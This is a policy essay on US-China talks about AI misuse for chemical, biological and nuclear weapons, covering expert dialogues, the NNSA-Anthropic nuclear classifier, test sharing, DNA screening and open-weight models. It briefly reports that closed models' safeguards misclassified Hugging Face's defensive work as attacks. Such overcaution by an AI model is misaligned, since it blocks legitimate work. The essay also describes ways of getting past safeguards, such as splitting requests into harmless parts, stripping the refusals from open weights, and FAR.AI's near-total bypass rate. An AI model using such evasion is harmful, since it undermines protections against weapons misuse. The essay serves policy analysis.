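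Concern about misuse by non-state actors can be traced partway from the unofficial talks to the official ones. Kahl raised the subject at a session, Chan developed it into an essay, and Tsinghua CISS later published an article recommending it as a starting point for the official dialogue. Bessent also spoke of non-state actors in May 2026, but he may not have taken the idea from the experts, since American officials had worried about terrorists and weapons long before Brookings wrote about AI. Mundie's role is the clearest reported link between unofficial and official talks, but he was taking the American government's proposals to the Chinese rather than bringing the experts' ideas to Washington.

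The talks have had smaller, more visible effects. They gave each country a group of people who know the other side's arguments, and they continued when official contact stopped. Hass says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others made sudden progress. David Edelman, another participant, points out in the same podcast that officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every issue. When a president suddenly orders talks on AI, it helps if someone has already done that work.

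### What the experts cannot do

Fu and Allen wrote that their shared understandings reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments. This distinction also mattered in a longer series of talks on nuclear weapons. In September 2020, the American research centre CGSR brought together a dozen experts from each country to review two decades of that dialogue. The two sides still hadn't settled whether or how to resume official talks.

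It is also hard for outsiders to judge how independent Chinese experts are. Universities such as Tsinghua are state institutions, and their staff may need official approval to attend a meeting abroad or publish with foreigners. If so, a Chinese scholar's agreement is some evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, but weaker evidence of what the scholar privately thinks. Xiao's comments suggest that scholars have some freedom. She said in 2025 that academics should go ahead with subjects the government might not yet be ready to discuss. She also said that new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold, so unofficial talks aren't fully protected from the disputes that interrupt official ones.

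The experts' knowledge of military policy is limited. Schneider said in 2025 that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's armed forces. She said the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for Chinese ones. Chinese experts' own opinions couldn't take the place of those policies.

The more experts know, the more sensitive information they could reveal. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, warns that unofficial talks could disclose AI capabilities that a government has security reasons to keep secret. For example, a biologist who explained exactly where a model gives dangerous help would disclose such a capability, even if everyone in the room had good intentions.

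The same people also appear repeatedly in these talks. Fu helped found the Brookings dialogue and attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. All four founders of IDAIS were still taking part when it met in London. Xiao takes part in the Brookings dialogue, writes for the Tsinghua collection and comments in public on what the governments should do next. People who know each other can speak more frankly, but agreement among the same few people at several meetings is weaker evidence of a wider consensus than agreement among several separate groups. Both series also rely heavily on Tsinghua, so the university or the officials above it could end much of this contact.

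Schneider's games would be a good way to rehearse the incident channel, with mixed teams who aren't told which country the company or user in the case came from. But the duty officers and company staff who would handle a real warning need the practice most, and a Track 2 meeting excludes serving officials. The governments would have to send their duty officers, which would make the game a Track 1.5 exercise.

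## The proposal for a working group on biological, chemical and nuclear misuse

Experts in a Track 2 meeting can discuss AI and biological weapons, but only officials can decide what one government's specialists may tell another's. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Kimmel proposed that the US and Chinese governments set up a working group on one or two subjects. The group would begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to closer technical and political cooperation. Based on a small poll he had run, he suggested starting with AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives.

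### What thirteen experts thought

Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who were taking part in Track 2 talks on AI safety. Each person gave twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI two ratings from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance that talks would lead to meaningful progress) and one for value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

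When Kimmel combined the two scores, four topics ranked highest: AI's help with weapons and explosives, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The first three overlap heavily, so anyone who worries about bioterrorism would probably rate all three highly.

The former officials, who had negotiated with China, were much more pessimistic about feasibility. They gave a better than even chance only to talks on nuclear risk and on using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel links nuclear risk to the agreement between Biden and Xi, so the term seems to mean AI in decisions about nuclear weapons rather than chatbots that help people build them. If so, the former officials gave talks on misuse no better than an even chance.

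Misuse could still rank near the top because a high value score makes up for a low feasibility score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biological misuse scores 2.8 for feasibility and 4.8 for value, while software repair scores 3.3 and 3.6. Biological misuse has the higher total, 7.6 against 6.9, although talks on it are less likely to work. The Track 2 participants probably raised the totals for misuse further, since they rated nearly every topic more feasible than the former officials did.

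Choosing topics this way makes sense if a failed meeting does little harm. A 40% chance of making a biological attack less likely may well be worth more than a 60% chance of fixing some software. But a failed first meeting could discredit later ones, and an official who expects that would start with the easier subject.

Thirteen people are too few to establish the real odds. In a group of seven, changing one person's rating from 2 to 4 raises the average by almost 0.3 points, which could easily push a topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel found the participants through his professional contacts, with some referrals for the Track 2 group, so they may share his outlook. All the former officials were American, although progress depends just as much on Beijing.

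The gap between the groups is more interesting because it is in the same direction on almost every topic. The results on a dozen topics aren't separate findings, though, since a few generally optimistic people would raise the scores for all of them. Both groups also have reasons for their leanings. The former officials have sat through failed talks, and the Track 2 participants have spent a lot of time in meetings that make sense only if cooperation is possible.

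So the poll is best read as a list of what some experienced people would try first, with a warning from the former negotiators about how it might go. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which did not use a poll, suggests a similar subject. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it suggests, may be the most tractable topic for early talks, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread to third parties.

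There has since been a little movement on nuclear risk, which the former officials considered the safest choice. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, first met as a group in November 2026 and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, but announced nothing more specific, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Both governments already name the danger

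A working group would not need to persuade either side that the danger exists. China's main document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which lists nearly thirty AI risks and suggests countermeasures. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released the framework: a committee that writes technical standards and the national computer emergency centre. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

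Sheehan and Singer quote an entry on the danger of losing control over the information AI models can provide about missiles and about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The drafters are concerned because developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basics of these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, searching for documents and building an answer from what they find. According to the English wording in China Daily, a state newspaper, the drafters feared that terrorists could learn enough to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

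One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. The first version of the framework, from 2024, already included this rule, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The rule solves only part of the problem, because a model that can search for documents may find what its developers left out, and nobody can neatly separate the biology used for vaccines from that used for weapons. Chinese developers therefore have their own reasons to want better tests and filters.

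The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer think its drafters wrote it mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, partly because it was released during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations a week later. That domestic audience makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners would be. The first version also led to a plan for technical standards within about four months. But weapons are only one item in a long list, and China's binding AI rules have so far mostly covered political content.

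In the United States, both the Biden and Trump administrations have raised concerns that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI named these weapons. Trump revoked the order, but his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, including help with the same weapons.

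Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up more procedures, but biology is not their focus. According to the Asia Society briefing, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and security agencies then run secret tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Although the order is the American document with the most practical detail, it is therefore of limited use to a group on weapons, which would have to draw on work by other agencies and companies.

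### What the group could exchange

Xiao also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, though she proposes it for failures of advanced AI systems and treats biological misuse separately. The methods would overlap a great deal, because specialists could compare how they test models for either purpose. The table lists what the specialists could exchange on weapons, roughly from the safest to the most sensitive.

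| Subject | What a government could share | What it would keep back | The danger in sharing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | The kinds of people who misuse models, and what they try to get | Names, conversations and intelligence sources | It could expose an investigation or an informant. |
| Evaluation methods | How testers choose tasks, recruit participants and score answers | The questions and the correct answers | The questions could guide a weapon-maker. |
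| Safeguard designs | How filters and human reviewers work together, and how often they make mistakes | The exact signs that set off a filter | People could word their questions to avoid it. |
| Screening of DNA orders | Rules for checking customers and the DNA they order | Customers' details and any secret list of dangerous sequences | It could expose commercial secrets or help people evade the checks. |
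| Test results | Whether a model reached an agreed level of danger | Detailed scores for each task | The scores could show an attacker which model to use. |

Threat descriptions are a sensible start because some are already public, including Anthropic's five biological cases. Kimmel wants officials to share the incidents they have seen and what they learned. For example, American officials could describe how a user split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, without saying what the user asked.

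The working group would next discuss evaluation methods. A Chinese laboratory planning a trial with novices could learn from the American one in 2025, which was too small to detect a moderate benefit from AI. An earlier article by MacCarthy and Schonander cites a Cold War precedent in which Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. Those techniques helped the two governments verify limits they had agreed on or were negotiating. An exchange on AI testing would not be tied to any such limits, so officials might find it harder to keep the specialists' work going.

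Chemical weapons may be an easier first subject than biological ones. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has public lists of controlled chemicals and an international inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither. Specialists could refer to the chemical lists without revealing their governments' secret concerns.

### How an American agency shared nuclear secrets without revealing them

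The US government and companies already exchange sensitive information about weapons and AI. The NNSA, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, knows which questions would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic can see what people ask its Claude models, but it couldn't judge by itself which nuclear questions were concerning.

In April 2024 the NNSA began trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude, a kind of test known as red teaming. It worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had tested a leading model in one before, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the two organisations started to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's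 *Nuclear safeguards for AI* sets out the steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list's level of secrecy low enough to give it to the company.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic wrote artificial questions, some dangerous and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
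4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then made changes, and the two repeated the process.

The NNSA could keep its classified knowledge, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

In early testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all questions correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the questions were dangerous, so a set of 300 would contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

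Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects is harmless, so even a fairly accurate classifier can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose that ten out of 100,000 such conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier still performed well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

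A US-China group could copy the procedure without sharing the list. American officials could explain the four steps, the mix of questions and the kinds of mistakes that appeared later. China has its own nuclear weapons scientists, who could draw up a list for Chinese companies. Chinese officials would learn little from the American list about how to build a nuclear weapon, because China already has them. The greater risk is that the list would leak to people without nuclear weapons, who could use it to phrase their questions to get past the filter.

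The same approach would be harder to use for biology. Governments hold much of the most sensitive nuclear knowledge, so one agency can say with authority what is dangerous. Knowledge of pathogens is spread across journals, hospitals, universities and companies, and most people who ask about pathogens are doing ordinary work. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions in Fable 5 suggests how hard it is to block only the dangerous ones.

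### Why a good test is dangerous to share

To test whether an AI model could help make a biological weapon, testers have to ask it questions that a weapon-maker would need answered. They also need the correct answers to grade its replies. Anyone who obtains both the questions and the answers has a list of the main obstacles to making a weapon and how to overcome them.

Easy questions with textbook answers avoid this problem, but they measure uplift poorly. The closer a test's questions get to real obstacles, the more informative the test becomes and the more dangerous it is to give to another government.

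The techniques for testing safeguards carry a similar risk, because a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards is also useful to an attacker. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, but not share their methods of prompting models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology.

IAPS describes two ways unofficial talks could backfire, and both would apply to official talks. Participants could spread knowledge of how to build AI with more dangerous abilities, or reveal abilities their side wanted to hide. Sharing a single test result could do both. If Americans reported that a new model was much better at one difficult laboratory problem, an attacker would know which model to try, and China's government would know how far American AI had advanced.

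Sharing questions can also ruin the test. A developer that knows them in advance can train its model to refuse those particular questions, which raises the model's safety score without making it much safer.

The simplest precaution is for each side to explain how it designs a test and write its own questions. The scores wouldn't be comparable, since a model that gets 60% on a Chinese test might get 30% or 90% on an American one. But Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. That is one executive's impression, but it suggests that two teams can reach the same broad conclusion without seeing each other's questions, which would make comparable scores less important.

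Another option is to test the same skills on a harmless task, such as work with a safe organism. Both sides could use identical materials and compare results directly. But they would have to judge how well success on the safe task predicts success on a dangerous one. A harmless task also can't show whether the safeguards work, because the model isn't meant to refuse it.

The two governments could also each run a secret test and tell the other only whether a model had reached an agreed level of danger. The receiving side would have to trust the result, but it could partly check the test. Each side could publish a digital fingerprint of its questions beforehand, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. An agreed examiner could later use the code to confirm that nobody had swapped in easier questions. The code would not prove that the original questions were any good.

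### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies around the world make DNA to order. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is and has a specialist review anything suspicious. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. They include GenScript, which makes much of its DNA in China.

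Screening has two advantages as a subject for the group. It can stop a buyer whichever AI model they used, including one they downloaded and stripped of its safeguards. It also does not slow AI companies, so neither government would have to worry about falling behind.

Suppliers that don't screen orders are the weak point. Screening costs money and annoys legitimate customers, so a company that skips it can be cheaper and faster. A Chinese rule similar to the one Washington introduced in November 2026 would close one large gap, and agreed test orders would show whether suppliers followed it.

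The two sides could compare their rules and their checks on customers with little risk. The databases are more sensitive, because anyone who reads a carefully chosen list of dangerous sequences learns what to look for. Suppliers also don't want to show customers' orders to outsiders. Researchers from the United States, China and Europe have designed a free system called SecureDNA that avoids much of this problem. It encrypts both the orders and the list, so the supplier learns whether an order matches something dangerous without seeing the full list, and the people who run the system don't see the order. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a co-founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, was among the designers.

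Sharing the names of refused customers would be much harder. If an American company turns away a suspicious buyer, a warning could stop the same person from ordering in China. But the buyer might be an honest scientist with an unusual project, and the warning would give a foreign government that person's name and some idea of their research. The governments would need rules on how serious a suspicion must be before they share a name, and how long the other government may keep the information.

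AI can also weaken the screening. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers told suppliers before publishing, and software updates fixed most of the problem. They left the most sensitive details with a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which releases them only to people it has vetted. The US-China group could use a similar arrangement for its most dangerous test questions, if both governments agreed on who should hold them.

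### What the group should produce

Supporters of such a group disagree about whether its members should only exchange information, agree on red lines or negotiate limits on AI development. Trump hasn't settled the question. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November 2026 he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ he gave no details of what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them. The term could mean anything from shared advice to a legal limit.

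#### Exchange without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to follow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, with no bargaining. The group's two main tasks, which they take from Christina Knight and Scott Singer, would be to develop a shared understanding of the risks and best practices for reducing them. They don't want the two sides to aim for shared norms. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November is close to this design.

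This design needs very little verification because neither side promises anything. One side could still share only outdated methods while learning from the other. The other side's specialists would notice fairly soon, since they can test each method on their own country's models.

Each government also has something to gain. Former American officials think talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Because that argument is public, it may make Chinese officials more guarded. Teng, a Chinese commentator quoted in China Daily, supports cooperation on model testing and against attacks by non-state actors, and calls it "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

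The main weakness is that sharing information won't lead a country to adopt a safeguard that would leave it worse off if it acted alone. Suppose a safeguard sets back the country that adopts it by 3 units, through lost sales or slower research, and prevents 2 units of damage in each country. A country that acts alone loses 3 and gains 2, so it doesn't act. If both adopt the safeguard, each loses 3 and gains 4, so both are better off. Sharing information doesn't bring this about because both already know that the safeguard works. If the loss were 1 unit, each country would adopt the safeguard alone as soon as it learned how.

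MacCarthy and Schonander's design therefore suits cheap improvements, such as a better test or a more precise filter. It would do much less to persuade a company to hold back a profitable model.

#### Agreed red lines

Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines in several areas, including biosecurity and use by non-state actors, as part of a system for managing crises. A red line for biology might forbid releasing any model that substantially helps an untrained person make a known pathogen.

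The governments would have to agree on what "substantially" means and how to measure it, so they would again face the problem of sharing tests. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5 shows how fine the judgement can be. If a Chinese company announced that its own model could help capable attackers but fell short of the company's higher threshold, many people in Washington would probably accuse it of cheating.

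A red line about what companies do would be easier to check than one about what models can do. The governments could agree that developers should not release a leading model until they have tested it for biological misuse and published a summary. Outsiders could see whether the summary existed, though they couldn't tell whether the test was thorough.

Beijing would look closely at who wrote the rules, because if American experts defined the danger and designed the test, a Chinese company that failed it might lose foreign customers to American rivals. American developers submit their models for government testing voluntarily, so if the president promised that all of them would do so, he would need their consent or a new law to keep the promise.

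Red lines could also define what counts as an incident for the new warning channel, which has no such definition. The governments could adopt a red line for that purpose without promising to block the release of any model.

#### Mutual constraints

Chris McGuire goes furthest and wants agreements that would probably limit how China develops AI, along with "modest constraints" on what American systems can do. This could solve the problem of expensive safeguards, since each country would accept the cost in return for the other doing the same.

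It would also need the most verification. If the two sides agreed not to train a certain kind of model, each would want to know what was happening in the other's data centres. If they agreed to release such models only with strict safeguards, each would have to check products that companies update constantly. A country that cheated could gain commercially, so neither could simply trust the other to comply.

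McGuire's wording would probably worry Beijing as well, because he describes only the American constraints as modest. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. A Chinese official could conclude that the agreement was meant to preserve that lead. Kimmel thinks China approaches AI much as it does nuclear weapons, preferring to catch up before it negotiates.

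The United States might not accept constraints either. Trump has resisted rules that could slow American companies, and Semafor reports that opinion in Washington about talks with China doesn't divide strictly by party. Some sceptics there think even a dialogue could backfire. A treaty limiting American models would be far harder to defend to them than a meeting about testing.

#### Starting small without stopping there

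These designs can follow one another. Kimmel would start by exchanging information and build from there, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. But specialists could compare methods for years without any company changing its practices.

To prevent this, each side could report at every meeting what had changed since the last one, for example that a developer had added a filter or a DNA supplier had started screening. Neither government would have to act because the other had, so this would still be parallel action. Each side could check some of the other's claims by trying the filter or placing a test order. If officials had nothing to report for two or three meetings in a row, they would have good reason to ask whether the easy measures had run out and harder bargaining should begin.

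## Open-weight models as a subject for the talks

A developer that finds a weakness in a model on its own servers can add a filter the same day, but it can't add one to copies that other people have already downloaded. This makes open-weight models a hard subject for talks on biological and chemical weapons. Chinese developers release almost all their models with open weights, and the US government encourages American developers to do the same, so neither government is well placed to ask the other to stop these releases.

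### What changes when anyone can download a model

Anthropic was able to find its five biological cases partly because people used Claude through the company's own systems, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer can't notice a worrying pattern of questions, close an account or alert a government.

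The safeguards also protect less, because anyone who has the weights can change the parts of the model that make it refuse. Most people couldn't do this themselves, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. If the developer later improves the safeguards, only people who choose to install the update will have them, and a would-be attacker won't install it.

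The developer also can't take a model back once it has released the weights, though it can open a closed model at any time.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expert staff, so Tse and colleagues think the danger from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. These barriers may not last long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

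Open models also have benefits for safety, which a ban would remove along with the danger. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to investigate, because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its work as an attack. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and outside researchers can examine how it works.

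### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

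The leading open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese. Models from Z.ai, which makes the GLM series, and from DeepSeek rank next after Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8.

Other estimates put the gap higher. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simple, standard set-ups, without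 the software tools that developers train them to use.

The gap of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 applies only to cyber tasks. Import AI (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far in a simulated attack on a company network as a Claude model released less than seven months earlier. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months is also for cyber skills.

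None of these figures measures the gap in biology or chemistry, which negotiators would need to know for talks on weapons. That gap could be smaller if most of the useful knowledge is in published papers that every developer trains on, or larger if careful reasoning about failed experiments matters more.

The length of the gap matters because it is roughly how long governments have to prepare. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If open models trail by four months in biology too, one would have reached that level in about October 2026. If the gap is eight months, one would reach it in about February 2027. These dates are rough guesses, but either would leave less time than two governments usually need to negotiate an agreement.

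### What tests of Chinese models have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have written a framework for judging such dangers. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections, and in the red zone the developer should stop.

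The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to leading models. Three other sources are relevant to Chinese models and weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported on Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform. The US government published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to break DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards.

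| Test | Models | What it measured | Result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*) | Leading models of the time | Biological and chemical risk against the yellow and red lines | No model crossed a red line. The testers couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone. | How dangerous the models released since then are |
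| Concordia AI, July 2026 (AI Safety in China) | A range of leading models | Indices of risk | The indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. | How much more likely an attack has become |
| US government, July 2026 (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, other Chinese models and American models | How often a model answers sensitive biology questions, and in how much detail | GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but far more often than the American ones. | Whether the answers were correct, or anything about chemical weapons |
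| FAR.AI, 2026 (*Security Stress Test*) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Whether testers could get past its safeguards, and how capable it then was | They succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology and chemistry. | Whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon |

CAISI's result is a minimum, because the centre tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, and an attacker who removed them would get more answers. However, the testers scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers to every question would also look dangerous.

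CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ordinary science questions. The model answered 91.4% of graduate-level multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On harder problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. GLM-5.2's results show broad scientific knowledge, but they don't measure uplift.

Several of the newer tests no longer cover biology. Shanghai AI Laboratory's updated technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five risks, including cyberattacks and self-replication, but not biological or chemical weapons. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities.

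No one appears to have published a test of how much any Chinese open-weight model from 2026 would help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Companies and governments may well have run such tests privately, but without even a general public result, an American official who calls these models a grave danger and a Chinese official who calls that an exaggeration are both largely guessing.

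At least one senior Chinese developer takes the danger seriously. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the technology company Tencent, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models would "soon" be capable enough in biology to do harm, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent says it deliberately limited its new Hy4 model so that the model can't turn basic biological knowledge into practical laboratory instructions, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia.

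### Should the governments discuss open release at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not use the talks to press China to restrict open models. Chinese companies give their models away so that businesses at home and abroad will build on them, and Beijing would see American pressure as an attempt to hold those companies back. The strategy has worked well so far. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

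Chinese scholars have given the same warning. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter, as quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also said China would not accept a risk assessment system that the United States had defined alone.

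Some Americans give Beijing reason to doubt that an American request to hold back a model is only about pathogens. An article in Just Security, for example, calls for more testing of Chinese models and also for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

Washington would also be asking for something it doesn't ask of its own companies. The Biden administration examined open models in July 2024 and recommended no restrictions. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value" and promised to support them. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic, whose models are closed, didn't sign.

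The argument for raising the subject anyway is that open weights conflict with the purpose of the talks. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but publishing a model's weights gives it to every non-state actor with the hardware to run it. Before the September summit, Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* described the popularity of Chinese open models as a sign of how little safeguards can do when they depend on the developer. If the best closed models refuse dangerous questions and an open one a few months behind them doesn't, a terrorist will use the open one, and talks that covered only closed models would improve the safety of the models an attacker is least likely to use.

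American restrictions may even make this worse. When Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, it gave companies abroad a reason to consider Chinese open models, which the US government cannot switch off, according to the Asia Society briefing.

MacCarthy and Schonander oppose pressure, but they would welcome joint work on making open models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem. The governments could follow that advice and still discuss how each decides when a model is too dangerous to publish.

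### Beijing's policy is already changing

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts in July 2026 thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules on open release. In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Anyone abroad can download an open-weight model, so a strict version of this rule would be hard to reconcile with releasing such models openly.

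Companies have also restricted their models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Nearly all of this is about cyberattacks, and safety is only one of the motives. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets to keep under control. A government with that aim might withhold a dangerous model from foreigners while its own agencies kept using it. Still, the changes weaken the claim that Beijing will never limit open release, and they came without an American demand. A public demand now could make it harder for Chinese officials to go further, because they would appear to be giving in.

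Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open release. But the Trivium podcast suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would then withhold information about what had happened. If so, the United States and China would need to agree before any attack on how to share information.

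### Options between silence and a ban

#### Testing the model an attacker would use

Developers normally test a model in the form they plan to release, which isn't enough for an open model because others can change it. Tse and colleagues want developers to find out what a capable, well-funded group could get from the model after changing it, and they cite a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers that did this for biology and cyberattacks. The developer should then compare the result with what people can already get from other models, since a new model adds little danger if an equally capable one has been online for months.

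Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison has a weakness. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the one before. Each release looks harmless, but after ten of them the chance has risen by about 63%. Developers therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could have done in 2025.

Testing should be the easiest option for the two governments to discuss, because it doesn't commit anyone to withholding a model. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent have already contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which recommends testing models for dangerous abilities before release wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends closer coordination between countries on open models, though it doesn't represent any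 government's position.

#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's safeguards can't expose knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better than models whose developers add protections afterwards, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. Unlike a filter on a company's server, this protection stays with the model when someone downloads it.

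Even if a developer filters dangerous material out of a model's training data, a user can still supply the missing information in a document. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities, so a developer may remove too little or too much.

China's safety framework already recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, so the two sides would start from something Beijing has endorsed. They could compare how they decide what to remove without exchanging the sensitive material. Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, so they would struggle to check that the company had removed this material, but they could test whether the finished model could reproduce the information.

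#### Holding back only the most dangerous models

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the November 2026 framework together, which matters because Z.ai profits from open models and still accepts that some should stay closed. The framework keeps the three zones and adapts them to open release:

- Green: the developer publishes the weights, because even an altered version would pose an acceptable risk.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages, gives it only to vetted users, or keeps it on its own servers while testing continues.
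- Red: the developer suspends the release.

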